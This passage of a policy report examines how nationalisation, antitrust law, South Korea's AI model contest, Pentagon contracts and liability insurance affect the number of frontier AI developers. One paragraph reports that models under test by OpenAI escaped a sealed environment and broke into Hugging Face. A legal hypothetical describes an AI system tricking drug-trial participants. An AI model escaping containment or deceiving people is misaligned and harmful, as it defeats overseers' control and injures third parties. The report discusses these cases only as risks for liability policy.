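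A common owner could still weaken competition between the developers. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, argues that government directors would manage the industry as a whole and have little reason to let one company take customers from another. For the same reason, American law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. A compulsory transfer might also discourage entrants. Investors who put $10 billion into a new lab and expected to lose half their stake would need the lab to be worth $20 billion to break even.

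Full nationalisation would give the government control as well as income. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue for nationalising the companies if they fail financially. They note that leading models lose their value within months and that nearly equivalent open models are free, so the companies may never earn enough to satisfy investors. Public labs could then develop models openly, while utilities ran the data centres. The labs would also spend less on rival training runs.

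Two public labs would still be two developers, so this plan would reduce the number only if the government combined them. It could even keep the number higher by saving companies that would otherwise close. The financial premise is also uncertain. OpenAI's own documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, but Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter in June.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that neither country will start by seizing labs outright. The most likely American outcome, it argues, is an arrangement like the defence industry's, in which labs stay privately owned but depend on the government and must give it priority in a crisis. China can already steer its labs through permits, state customers and access to chips, and a takeover might drive away the researchers it needs. Greater state control of this kind could leave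 the number of developers unchanged in both countries.

### What the US government could legally do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate scarce materials and require companies to fill government orders first. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting rule, and the Trump administration has used it to acquire shares in companies outside AI. It does not let the president order two companies to merge. The original act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

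A forced merger would therefore probably need a new statute. In an emergency, a president might instead try to use the existing act to direct most new chips to one lab. The other labs would stay independent but could fall behind the frontier.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market value, for property it takes. In June investors were discussing valuations of about $1 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying both at that price would cost about $2 trillion, ten times the annual federal research budget of $200 billion. The price would be far lower after the financial collapse that Schneier and Sanders imagine. Senator Sanders's plan avoids a purchase by calling the transfer a tax, but the companies would surely argue in court that it was an uncompensated taking. They might also argue that it was a direct tax, which the Constitution generally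 requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

Google DeepMind would be especially awkward to buy. It shares chips, software and products with the rest of Google, so officials would have to separate the lab from its parent or buy a much larger company.

A voluntary merger has to satisfy antitrust law, which forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Officials often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. If two of six equal labs merged, the total would rise from about 1,667 to 2,222. Under guidelines adopted in 2023, officials presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100, to above 1,800. Encouragement from another part of the government is not enough to protect a merger. In March 1998, less than five years after the Last Supper, the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying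 Northrop Grumman, and Lockheed dropped the deal. Congress could exempt AI labs, but legislators would have to defend creating a more powerful company.

Antitrust officials have less reason to object when the buyer does not compete with the lab, as when SpaceX absorbed xAI. That merger did not change the number of developers, since the combined company continued to train Grok models and ranked fourth in July. If OpenAI had bought xAI and ended Grok, the number would have fallen by one.

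A government that buys an AI developer cannot make its researchers stay. Schneier and Sanders would pay them like civil servants and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Google or Meta could then hire the best of them, and some might start new labs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Higher pay would keep more researchers but raise the cost to taxpayers.

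### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI voluntarily committed in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website after the company restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn the promise. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to AGI, and no outsider has a clear right to enforce the promise. Anthropic had the top-ranked model in July and again in late November 2026, and OpenAI kept competing with it. If OpenAI kept the promise, the two companies would need antitrust advice before agreeing to stop competing.

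## National AI champions: South Korea's contest and Pentagon contracts

A government can also influence which companies develop frontier AI by choosing which ones to pay. A national champion is a company that a government selects and supports to represent the country in an industry. South Korea is picking its AI champions through a public contest that eliminates teams in rounds until two are left. The contest fixes the number of winners in advance, much like a numerical cap, but it limits only subsidies, and losing companies can still train models at their own expense. In the United States, the Pentagon has instead tried to shut out a supplier that was already at the frontier.

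### The Korean contest, round by round

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025. It wanted a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Fifteen groups of companies applied. The ministry rejected five after reading their documents and another five in August, according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). The ministry planned to drop one more team about every six months.

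| Date | Decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ministry selects LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage | 5 |
| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI go out | 3 |
| February 2026 | Motif Technologies joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Motif goes out | 3 |
| February 2027 (planned) | Ministry names the finalists | 2 |

The first five teams were to share 200 billion won, about $150 million, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. For the first round, the ministry rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, and lent them to the other three. The ministry spent about $45 million on data such as books, news articles and television footage. Each team could also claim about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, though only Upstage did.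 Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at roughly $350 million, less than 4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Support per team rises as the number of teams falls. Each team had around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the three remaining teams are getting about 1,000 each in the second half.

### Why Naver Cloud and Motif lost

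Both rounds allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to the opinion of outside experts and 25 to users' experience. The table's January scores come from The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, and its August scores come from Lee (2026), *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The January benchmark average is calculated by subtracting the other two averages from the total.

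| Category | LG, January | Average, January | Average, August | Gap between first and last, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40) | 33.6 | 30.4 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts (35) | 31.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users (25) | 25.0 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 5.0 |
| Total (100) | 90.2 | 79.7 | 68.9 | – |

NC AI finished last in January. The other four teams, including Naver Cloud, scored enough to advance, but the ministry disqualified Naver for using encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. Encoders are separate networks that turn images and sound into a form the main model can process. Their licence put no restrictions on Naver, but the ministry required each team to train its whole model from newly initialised weights, to prove that it could.

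Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry settled what teams could borrow only after they had submitted their models, so Naver had some reason to feel unlucky. Still, the contest was supposed to show that Korean companies could build a model without foreign help, and a winner that used Alibaba's vision and audio encoders would have been weaker evidence of that. Naver accepted the decision and did not appeal.

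Motif's elimination is harder to defend. Motif is a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, spun out of the software company Moreh in February 2025. Its Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in August, ten points more than Upstage's model. The ministry described the model as tenth in the world and the best from outside the United States and China. Motif came first on benchmarks, four points ahead of the weakest team, but last with both the experts, 2.4 points behind the leader, and the users, 5 points behind.

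A ten-point gap on the index usually separates one generation of models from the next, but it counted for at most four of the contest's 100 points. The ministry replied that Motif was weaker on usability and practical application. SK Telecom had put its model into large commercial services, and Upstage had connected its own to the web portal Daum. A programme meant to spread AI through the economy can reasonably reward such uses, but a phone company with millions of customers can demonstrate them more easily than a start-up can.

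The judging had other weaknesses. Users knew whose model they were trying, which may have helped the better-known teams. Kan and colleagues also heard that the experts feared foreign investors would take Motif's technology abroad. That worry was odd because the contest's rules require teams to publish their technical components.

Six labs scored above 50 in July. None of the four teams was a frontier developer by that standard, and the contest has so far chosen among companies just below the frontier.

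### What the losing companies did next

The ministry offered the place left empty in January to any qualified company, but the obvious candidates, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the messaging company Kakao, all said they were not considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Industry insiders said companies were reluctant because the contest tied up researchers and chips, any newcomer would be months behind, and a company that had already lost once had little to gain from risking another loss.

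In August 2026, Naver joined LG AI Research, the winner of the round that had eliminated Naver, to bid for a separate state project to build a cybersecurity model. 최 (2026) reported in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* that SK Telecom recruited Upstage for a rival bid on the day of the deadline. Four companies that had trained competing models thus formed two groups without any order from the government. Naver's group won, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

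Kakao and the telephone company KT were both rejected in August 2025. A year later the ministry chose them and SK Telecom to run a free chatbot service for the whole population, which has a 2027 budget of 250 billion won, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. NC AI, Naver and Motif have been applying their models in industries such as defence, shipbuilding and robotics (남 (2026), in *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*).

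So far, the contest has reduced the number of companies receiving one subsidy, but no company is known to have stopped developing models because of it. Companies such as Naver and Kakao can fairly easily withstand losing the subsidy because they have large businesses to fund their research and can win other government contracts. It's also unclear whether they will keep training large models from scratch, which costs much more than adapting an existing model for shipyards.

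Motif is the more informative case, though the evidence from it is mixed. The ministry rejected it in the original selection of August 2025, but Motif carried on without support and was strong enough to win the empty place six months later. However, it produced its best model only after winning that place. Motif had 768 B200s, the number the ministry was providing to a team, so most or all of its chips probably came from the contest. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. Motif had raised $17 million from investors in total, so another model at the same cost would use up nearly all of that, before salaries.

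They think Motif may have to move abroad to find money and chips. Such a move would reduce the number of developers in South Korea but not the number worldwide.

### The 4.7 trillion won frontier programme

By September 2026 the ministry was doubting its design of the contest. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards, and newspapers reported that officials might cancel the final round. Ministers blamed rapid progress abroad, particularly Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was unconvinced, noting that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began.

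On 2 October the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, announced that the contest would continue but that a separate frontier programme would start in 2027. The government would put in 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), about ten times the contest's budget. Most of it, 3.85 trillion won, would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Another 800 billion won would pay for about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data.

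If one Rubin chip matches about eight H100s, a rough assumption, the programme would have the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, under 5% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. At the H100 speeds assumed earlier, the programme's chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, or one of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and set the goal at roughly the level of the best Chinese open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

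The programme reverses the contest's approach of dividing chips among several teams. Ryu said that companies and experts had agreed that Korea could not catch up that way. He also admitted that elimination had stigmatised the losers, but he considered this unavoidable because resources were scarce.

At first the ministry considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament on 23 October that it had changed its mind because the contest gives a company about 1,000 chips, and giving the finalists the more than 10,000 planned for the frontier programme would look like favouritism. The ministry therefore decided to hold a new competition and to buy shares instead of giving grants (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Companies outside the contest may apply, including start-ups. Buying shares also gives taxpayers a return if the model succeeds.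 The state-owned Korea Development Bank must first review the investment.

One way to organise this would be a special purpose company, a firm created for a single project, with the government and several AI companies as shareholders. Bae said in October that he had not decided on one. Opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha objected that a company with 16 trillion won of capital, about 11 trillion of it private, could become a monopoly for a favoured few, and that the government might pressure businesses to invest.

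Some experts doubt that the country needs both programmes. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public agencies to choose the frontier model once it exists. Bae answers that factories often need a cheaper, faster or more specialised model. This is a good reason to subsidise small models, but the contest began with a different aim, the 95% target. The finalists may now choose between joining the frontier programme and adapting their models for industry, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026).

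The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and left the programme's funding largely intact. Officials had planned to invite applications as soon as it passed and to choose the recipient around February (이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*), with work beginning in March. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to reserve some chips for small companies and universities. He also argues that it should buy Korean AI services instead of building its own, because a start-up with one public customer can more easily find others (김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

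### Pentagon contracts and the designation of Anthropic

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which were already frontier developers. The department remained free to buy from others. Meta did not receive one of these contracts but was among the six labs above 50 points in July 2026, so a lab did not need one to reach the frontier.

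In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks broke down at the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day, according to the Center for American Progress.

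Hegseth initially announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That could have been far more damaging than losing a contract, because Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. Without them, Anthropic could hardly have trained another frontier model. But the formal designation in March covered only the use of Claude in work for the department.

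Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for airing the dispute in public. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, based on a different statute, while it considered the case. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could buy from the company. Neither ruling decided whether the designation was lawful, and the administration was still defending it in court in August.

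The direct loss was small. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, this would have been about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualised sales of almost $47 billion in May. Anthropic's finance chief had told the court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, mainly because other customers might leave. Some may have left, but annualised sales more than tripled in the first three months of the dispute, from about $14 billion in February. Anthropic also stayed at the frontier, ranking first in July.

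Anthropic and Motif both lost a government's favour, but Motif depended on it much more. It probably lost the chips it trained on, whereas Anthropic lost one of many customers.

### Mistral's support from France

France has backed Mistral, a company that had already emerged, so it did not need to eliminate other contenders. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in 2023. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in it, and the armed forces ministry has an agreement to use its models, but most of its money is private. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised in September 2025.

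By October 2026 Mistral had overtaken Motif as the leading developer outside the United States and China. France benefits from a champion that investors had already tested, but it has few alternatives if Mistral falls behind. South Korea has kept several capable companies as alternatives, at least for now.

### Fewer developers at home, more in the world

A champion policy can reduce the number of companies training large models in one country and still add a frontier developer to the world total. Suppose a government and its private partners have a budget $B$ and divide it equally among $m$ labs, and a lab must spend $F$ to reach the frontier. If the labs have no other money, the number that get there is

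$$n=\begin{cases}m & \text{if } B/m\ge F\\ 0 & \text{if } B/m<F\end{cases}$$

The Korean programme's 16 trillion won is about $12 billion, or $4 billion for each of the three remaining teams if split equally. If reaching the frontier costs $10 billion, none of the three could do it, but a single champion with the whole budget could. South Korea would then have fewer companies training large models, but the world would have one more frontier developer. If reaching the frontier costs only $3 billion, all three teams could do it, and pooling the money would leave the world with two fewer frontier developers.

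The cost is uncertain. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, which suggests a high figure, but that includes the cost of serving customers, and Motif came within a few points of the July frontier group with $15 million of computing. Money alone may not be enough, since a champion with plenty of chips can still make bad decisions or fail to hire good researchers.

The number of developers also depends on what happens to the companies that are not chosen. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage might stop training their own large models if a special purpose company took over their best staff. If they kept their teams and only bought shares in the new company, South Korea could end up with more developers than before. A forced merger would not let them keep separate teams.

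Other governments may make the same calculation. If ten countries each merged three labs that were below the frontier into one that reached it, the number of labs would fall from thirty to ten, but the number of frontier developers would rise by ten. Each country would have consolidated its own industry while adding a frontier competitor for the others, which would concern someone worried about racing.

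American restrictions could encourage national AI programmes. Kan and colleagues argue that the suspension of Fable and the delay to GPT-5.6 showed foreign businesses how easily they could lose access to American models, and that only a country with its own model and chips can fully avoid the risk. But the restrictions did not start the Korean programme. According to Park, the ministry sent its first draft budget to finance officials on 29 May, two weeks before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

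## Liability and compulsory insurance as barriers to entry

Unlike subsidies, which make frontier development cheaper for the companies a government chooses, liability law makes it more expensive for any company whose models might hurt someone. If the law also requires insurance, the company must pay part of that cost before any accident, and perhaps before it has any customers.

### Negligence and strict liability

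Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, a victim must prove that the injurer failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this rule is narrow. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. An AI developer that ran all the standard safety tests would therefore probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that users could get around the safeguards.

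Under strict liability, whoever causes an injury pays for it, even if they were careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way.

### The judgment-proof problem

Neither rule gives a company enough reason to be careful if it could not pay for the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Let $x$ be the cost of taking care, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident, $h$ the harm and $y$ the injurer's assets. Society is best off when the injurer minimises $x+p(x)h$, but a self-interested injurer under strict liability minimises

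$$x+p(x)\min(y,h)$$

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI lab $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The measure prevents $200 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. A lab with $20 billion in assets could pay for all the harm, so it would save that full amount in expected damages and buy the measure. A lab with $2 billion could pay for only a tenth of the harm, so it would save only $20 million and skip the measure.

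The poorer lab may also train a model that it shouldn't train at all, because it ignores most of the harm it might cause. A negligence rule reduces the problem of too little care. A lab that takes proper care owes nothing, so even one that couldn't pay in full may find care worthwhile. Strict liability gives it a weaker incentive, because care only lowers the chance of having to pay.

The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. A company with few assets has little reason to buy cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. If the law requires it to buy cover, it pays for more of the expected harm through its premium. This encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, the insured company may take less care than one that risks its own money.

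The premium also works as an entry fee. A later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, while a policy for $500,000 costs $5,000. The higher price rightly keeps out some people whose activity isn't worth the danger to others. It can also keep out people whose activity is worth the danger but who cannot pay beforehand, so the best requirement may be well below the full harm. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh), however, finds that a complete ban on people who couldn't pay may be best when care affects the size of an accident instead of its probability.

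### What $10 billion of cover would cost

If a law required every frontier developer to carry $10 billion of insurance cover and insurers charged 2% of that amount a year, each developer would pay $200 million a year.

| Developer's annual revenue | Premium as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 200% |
| $1 billion | 20% |
| $10 billion | 2% |
| $40 billion | 0.5% |

The premium would be negligible for the largest company but twice the revenue of the smallest. Comparing it with revenue overstates the burden on a start-up, however, because a start-up can also pay from the capital it raises. One that had raised $5 billion to reach the frontier could pay the first year's premium with 4% of it. Investors already pay for chips long before any revenue arrives, and they could pay for insurance too if they thought the company would succeed.

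Insurers might charge a newcomer 4% because it has no safety record, which would double its bill to $400 million. If the required cover instead rose with a model's capabilities, a young company might need only $500 million of cover, costing $10 million a year.

### Nuclear operators and the Price-Anderson Act

The main American precedent for compulsory catastrophe insurance is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed it after private insurers made clear that they would not cover reactors at a price utilities could afford, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory AI insurance on the same model.

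Owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the scheme contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors, so the two layers provide, in millions of dollars,

$$500+95\times158=15{,}510$$

A 5% surcharge can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. If the money runs out, Congress must consider whether to provide more relief, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but Congress has not promised to pay.

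The second layer is a fairly mild barrier to entry, because owners pay nothing until there is an accident, and what they then owe depends on how many reactors they have. The owner of one reactor would owe at most $165.9 million, and the owner of twenty at most $3.3 billion. The first layer is closer to a fixed fee, because a site with one reactor needs the same $500 million of cover as a site with several.

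In return, the Price-Anderson Act limits a newcomer's liability. After a $100 billion accident, victims or taxpayers would bear about $84 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the limit with encouraging private investment. Price-Anderson therefore looks more like a subsidy to entry than a barrier. Slow growth in demand, high interest rates and construction costs explain the later shortage of new reactors better than the cost of insurance.

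A similar scheme for AI might be harder on newcomers because there are so few developers to share the cost. CSIS describes a July 2026 proposal, written by insurers and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, for about $500 million of private insurance and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. If six developers divided a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $3.3 billion, and a start-up might go bankrupt paying for a rival's accident. Basing shares on revenue would avoid this. A seventh developer would reduce each share to $2.9 billion but might cause an accident that the others would have to help pay for, so incumbents would also have mixed feelings about its entry.

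CSIS adds that a reactor accident happens at one known site, whereas a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Congress would have to define much more carefully which events trigger payment.

### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making liability the main way of governing frontier AI. It combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. No court can collect compensation for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system, so Weil would make developers pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

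In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of

$$0.002\times\$1\text{ trillion}=\$2\text{ billion}$$

Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million.

A developer would also need insurance before it could deploy a dangerous model, unless it raised enough capital from investors to cover the risk itself. Weil's summary of the plan, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, extends this requirement to training. This would affect the number of developers more than a deployment requirement, since a company that insurers refused could not even build a frontier model.

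American law generally allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and courts are reluctant to award many times the ordinary damages. Weil answers that legislatures could change the rules. A harder objection is that the jury would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil admits this is difficult but replies that regulators need the same estimate to write safety rules, and have to make it earlier with less information. That reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator's mistaken estimate does not by itself make one company liable for $2 billion.

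The scheme also depends on having enough near misses. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are ten, the limit is ten times that loss. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger.

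One possible near miss came in July 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures of safeguards and containment. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

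Critics doubt that insurers can price such risks without past losses to study. Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of failures. Policies could also keep up with the technology, because insurers would renew them every year and reassess a developer before a new frontier training run. This reassessment would work much like a permit, with an insurer deciding instead of an official. Weil accepts that no insurer could cover losses like the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. Weil would make all frontier developers share the cost of such losses, as reactor owners do. In 2024 Weil rejected the Price-Anderson Act as a model because its liability limit lets companies ignore the worst outcomes.

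Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it should protect if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes an objection from Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, that differing state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers.

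Weil argues in a 2026 article that when a company has to slow down because it cannot afford the insurance premium, this is a sign that the system works. Shavell shows in his second paper that this is wrong when the company is useful but lacks cash. Whether Weil is right therefore depends largely on whether investors would lend a promising start-up the money for the premium.

### From SB 1047 to the bills of 2026

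California nearly enacted a liability law for frontier developers in 2024. The legislature approved SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state attorney general could have sued them. The $100 million threshold would have exempted most start-ups until they were close to the frontier.

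Anthropic opposed an earlier version of the bill and proposed liability only after a catastrophe, for companies whose safety plans fell short of best practice. Weil objected that best practice might not be good enough, and that a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody able to pay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill that September, arguing partly that its focus on the largest, most expensive models could miss dangerous smaller ones.

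More recent proposals either add liability or protect companies from it:

| Proposal | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Published July 2026 |
| US Senate draft | Duty of care to prevent catastrophes | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
| Ohio House Bill 628 | Presumption against liability for verified systems | In committee in August 2026 |
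| California SB 813 | Protection for certified developers | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Verification counts as evidence in court | Pilot starts July 2027 |

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, sets out a bill that would apply to models above 10²⁶ FLOP that are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or major disruption to critical infrastructure. The institute says start-ups are exempt, but a start-up that trained such a model would presumably become a frontier developer under the bill. At the prices assumed earlier, this could happen with its first $140 million training run.

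Developers that publish weights would remain liable for five years if modified versions cause a foreseeable catastrophe. This could discourage Amazon from releasing models like Ergo. If several developers contributed to a catastrophe, victims could collect full damages from any one of them, and would probably choose the richest.

The Senate draft would create a duty of care as well as a power to block models. If victims could sue over a breach, the duty would resemble negligence liability and burden careful start-ups less than strict liability would. Stan reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, which might block stricter liability rules in states such as California.

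The Ohio and Connecticut measures rely on licensed private verifiers. In Ohio, someone harmed by a verified system would need clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as misleading the verifier. This could help a start-up that can afford verification but not a large lawsuit. Weil thinks developers would pick lenient verifiers, much as banks once shopped for favourable credit ratings. Connecticut will license at most five verifiers, so developers there might have to wait for one.

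Legal protection also makes insurance less useful for encouraging safety, because insurers have little reason to monitor harms they will never pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers are pulling back from covering AI just as some reformers want to rely on them. According to CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could threaten a company's cover just by mentioning AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

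Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but only in small amounts. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in October 2025. The $10 billion in the hypothetical example is more than thirty times OpenAI's reported maximum.

No company is known to have bought cover on that scale. Anthropic warned in its prospectus in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurance did not even cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

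Insurers normally rely on few of their customers having accidents at the same time, but a fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also cannot easily see how carefully their customers use AI, so today's market does not meet Shavell's condition for insurance to encourage care.

CSIS recommends a shared database of AI incidents, licensed verifiers and, later, federal support for the largest losses. Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the CSIS research. Two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, are more optimistic and expect an insurance market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. That market took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that even then, insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security.

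If Congress required $10 billion of cover today, frontier labs might all have to stop training unless they could self-insure. Google's parent, Alphabet, could set aside $10 billion, but a start-up with $1 billion could not, even though it might be able to pay for the expected harm. A 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, for example, is an expected harm of $100 million a year. Requiring $300 million of cover would be more realistic, but it would add little to the $1 billion the start-up already stood to lose.

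Federal support could make large policies available to newcomers, at the cost of moving some of the risk to taxpayers.

### Could liability favour poorer companies?

Without compulsory insurance, strict liability might give start-ups an advantage over richer competitors. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. One has $1 trillion in assets and the other has $2 billion.

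| Developer's assets | Expected annual cost without compulsory cover | With $10 billion of compulsory cover |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | About $120 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $500 million |

The second column assumes that insurers charge only the expected cost of claims. Compulsory insurance makes entry more expensive for the poorer company, but it also removes about a fifth of that company's advantage. So a premium that looks unfair to a start-up may still be less than the cost of the danger the start-up creates.

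A company like Alphabet might respond to heavy liability by leaving frontier AI to companies with less to lose. It might also put its lab into a subsidiary with few assets, since shareholders normally aren't liable for a company's debts. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who control the injurer's actions. This would stop parent companies from using subsidiaries to avoid liability, but it could make it harder for start-ups to raise money if it also applied to investors.

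So far, lawsuits have not driven the richest parent companies out of frontier AI. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries but returned to the top of the model rankings in October. Much larger claims might make it reconsider.

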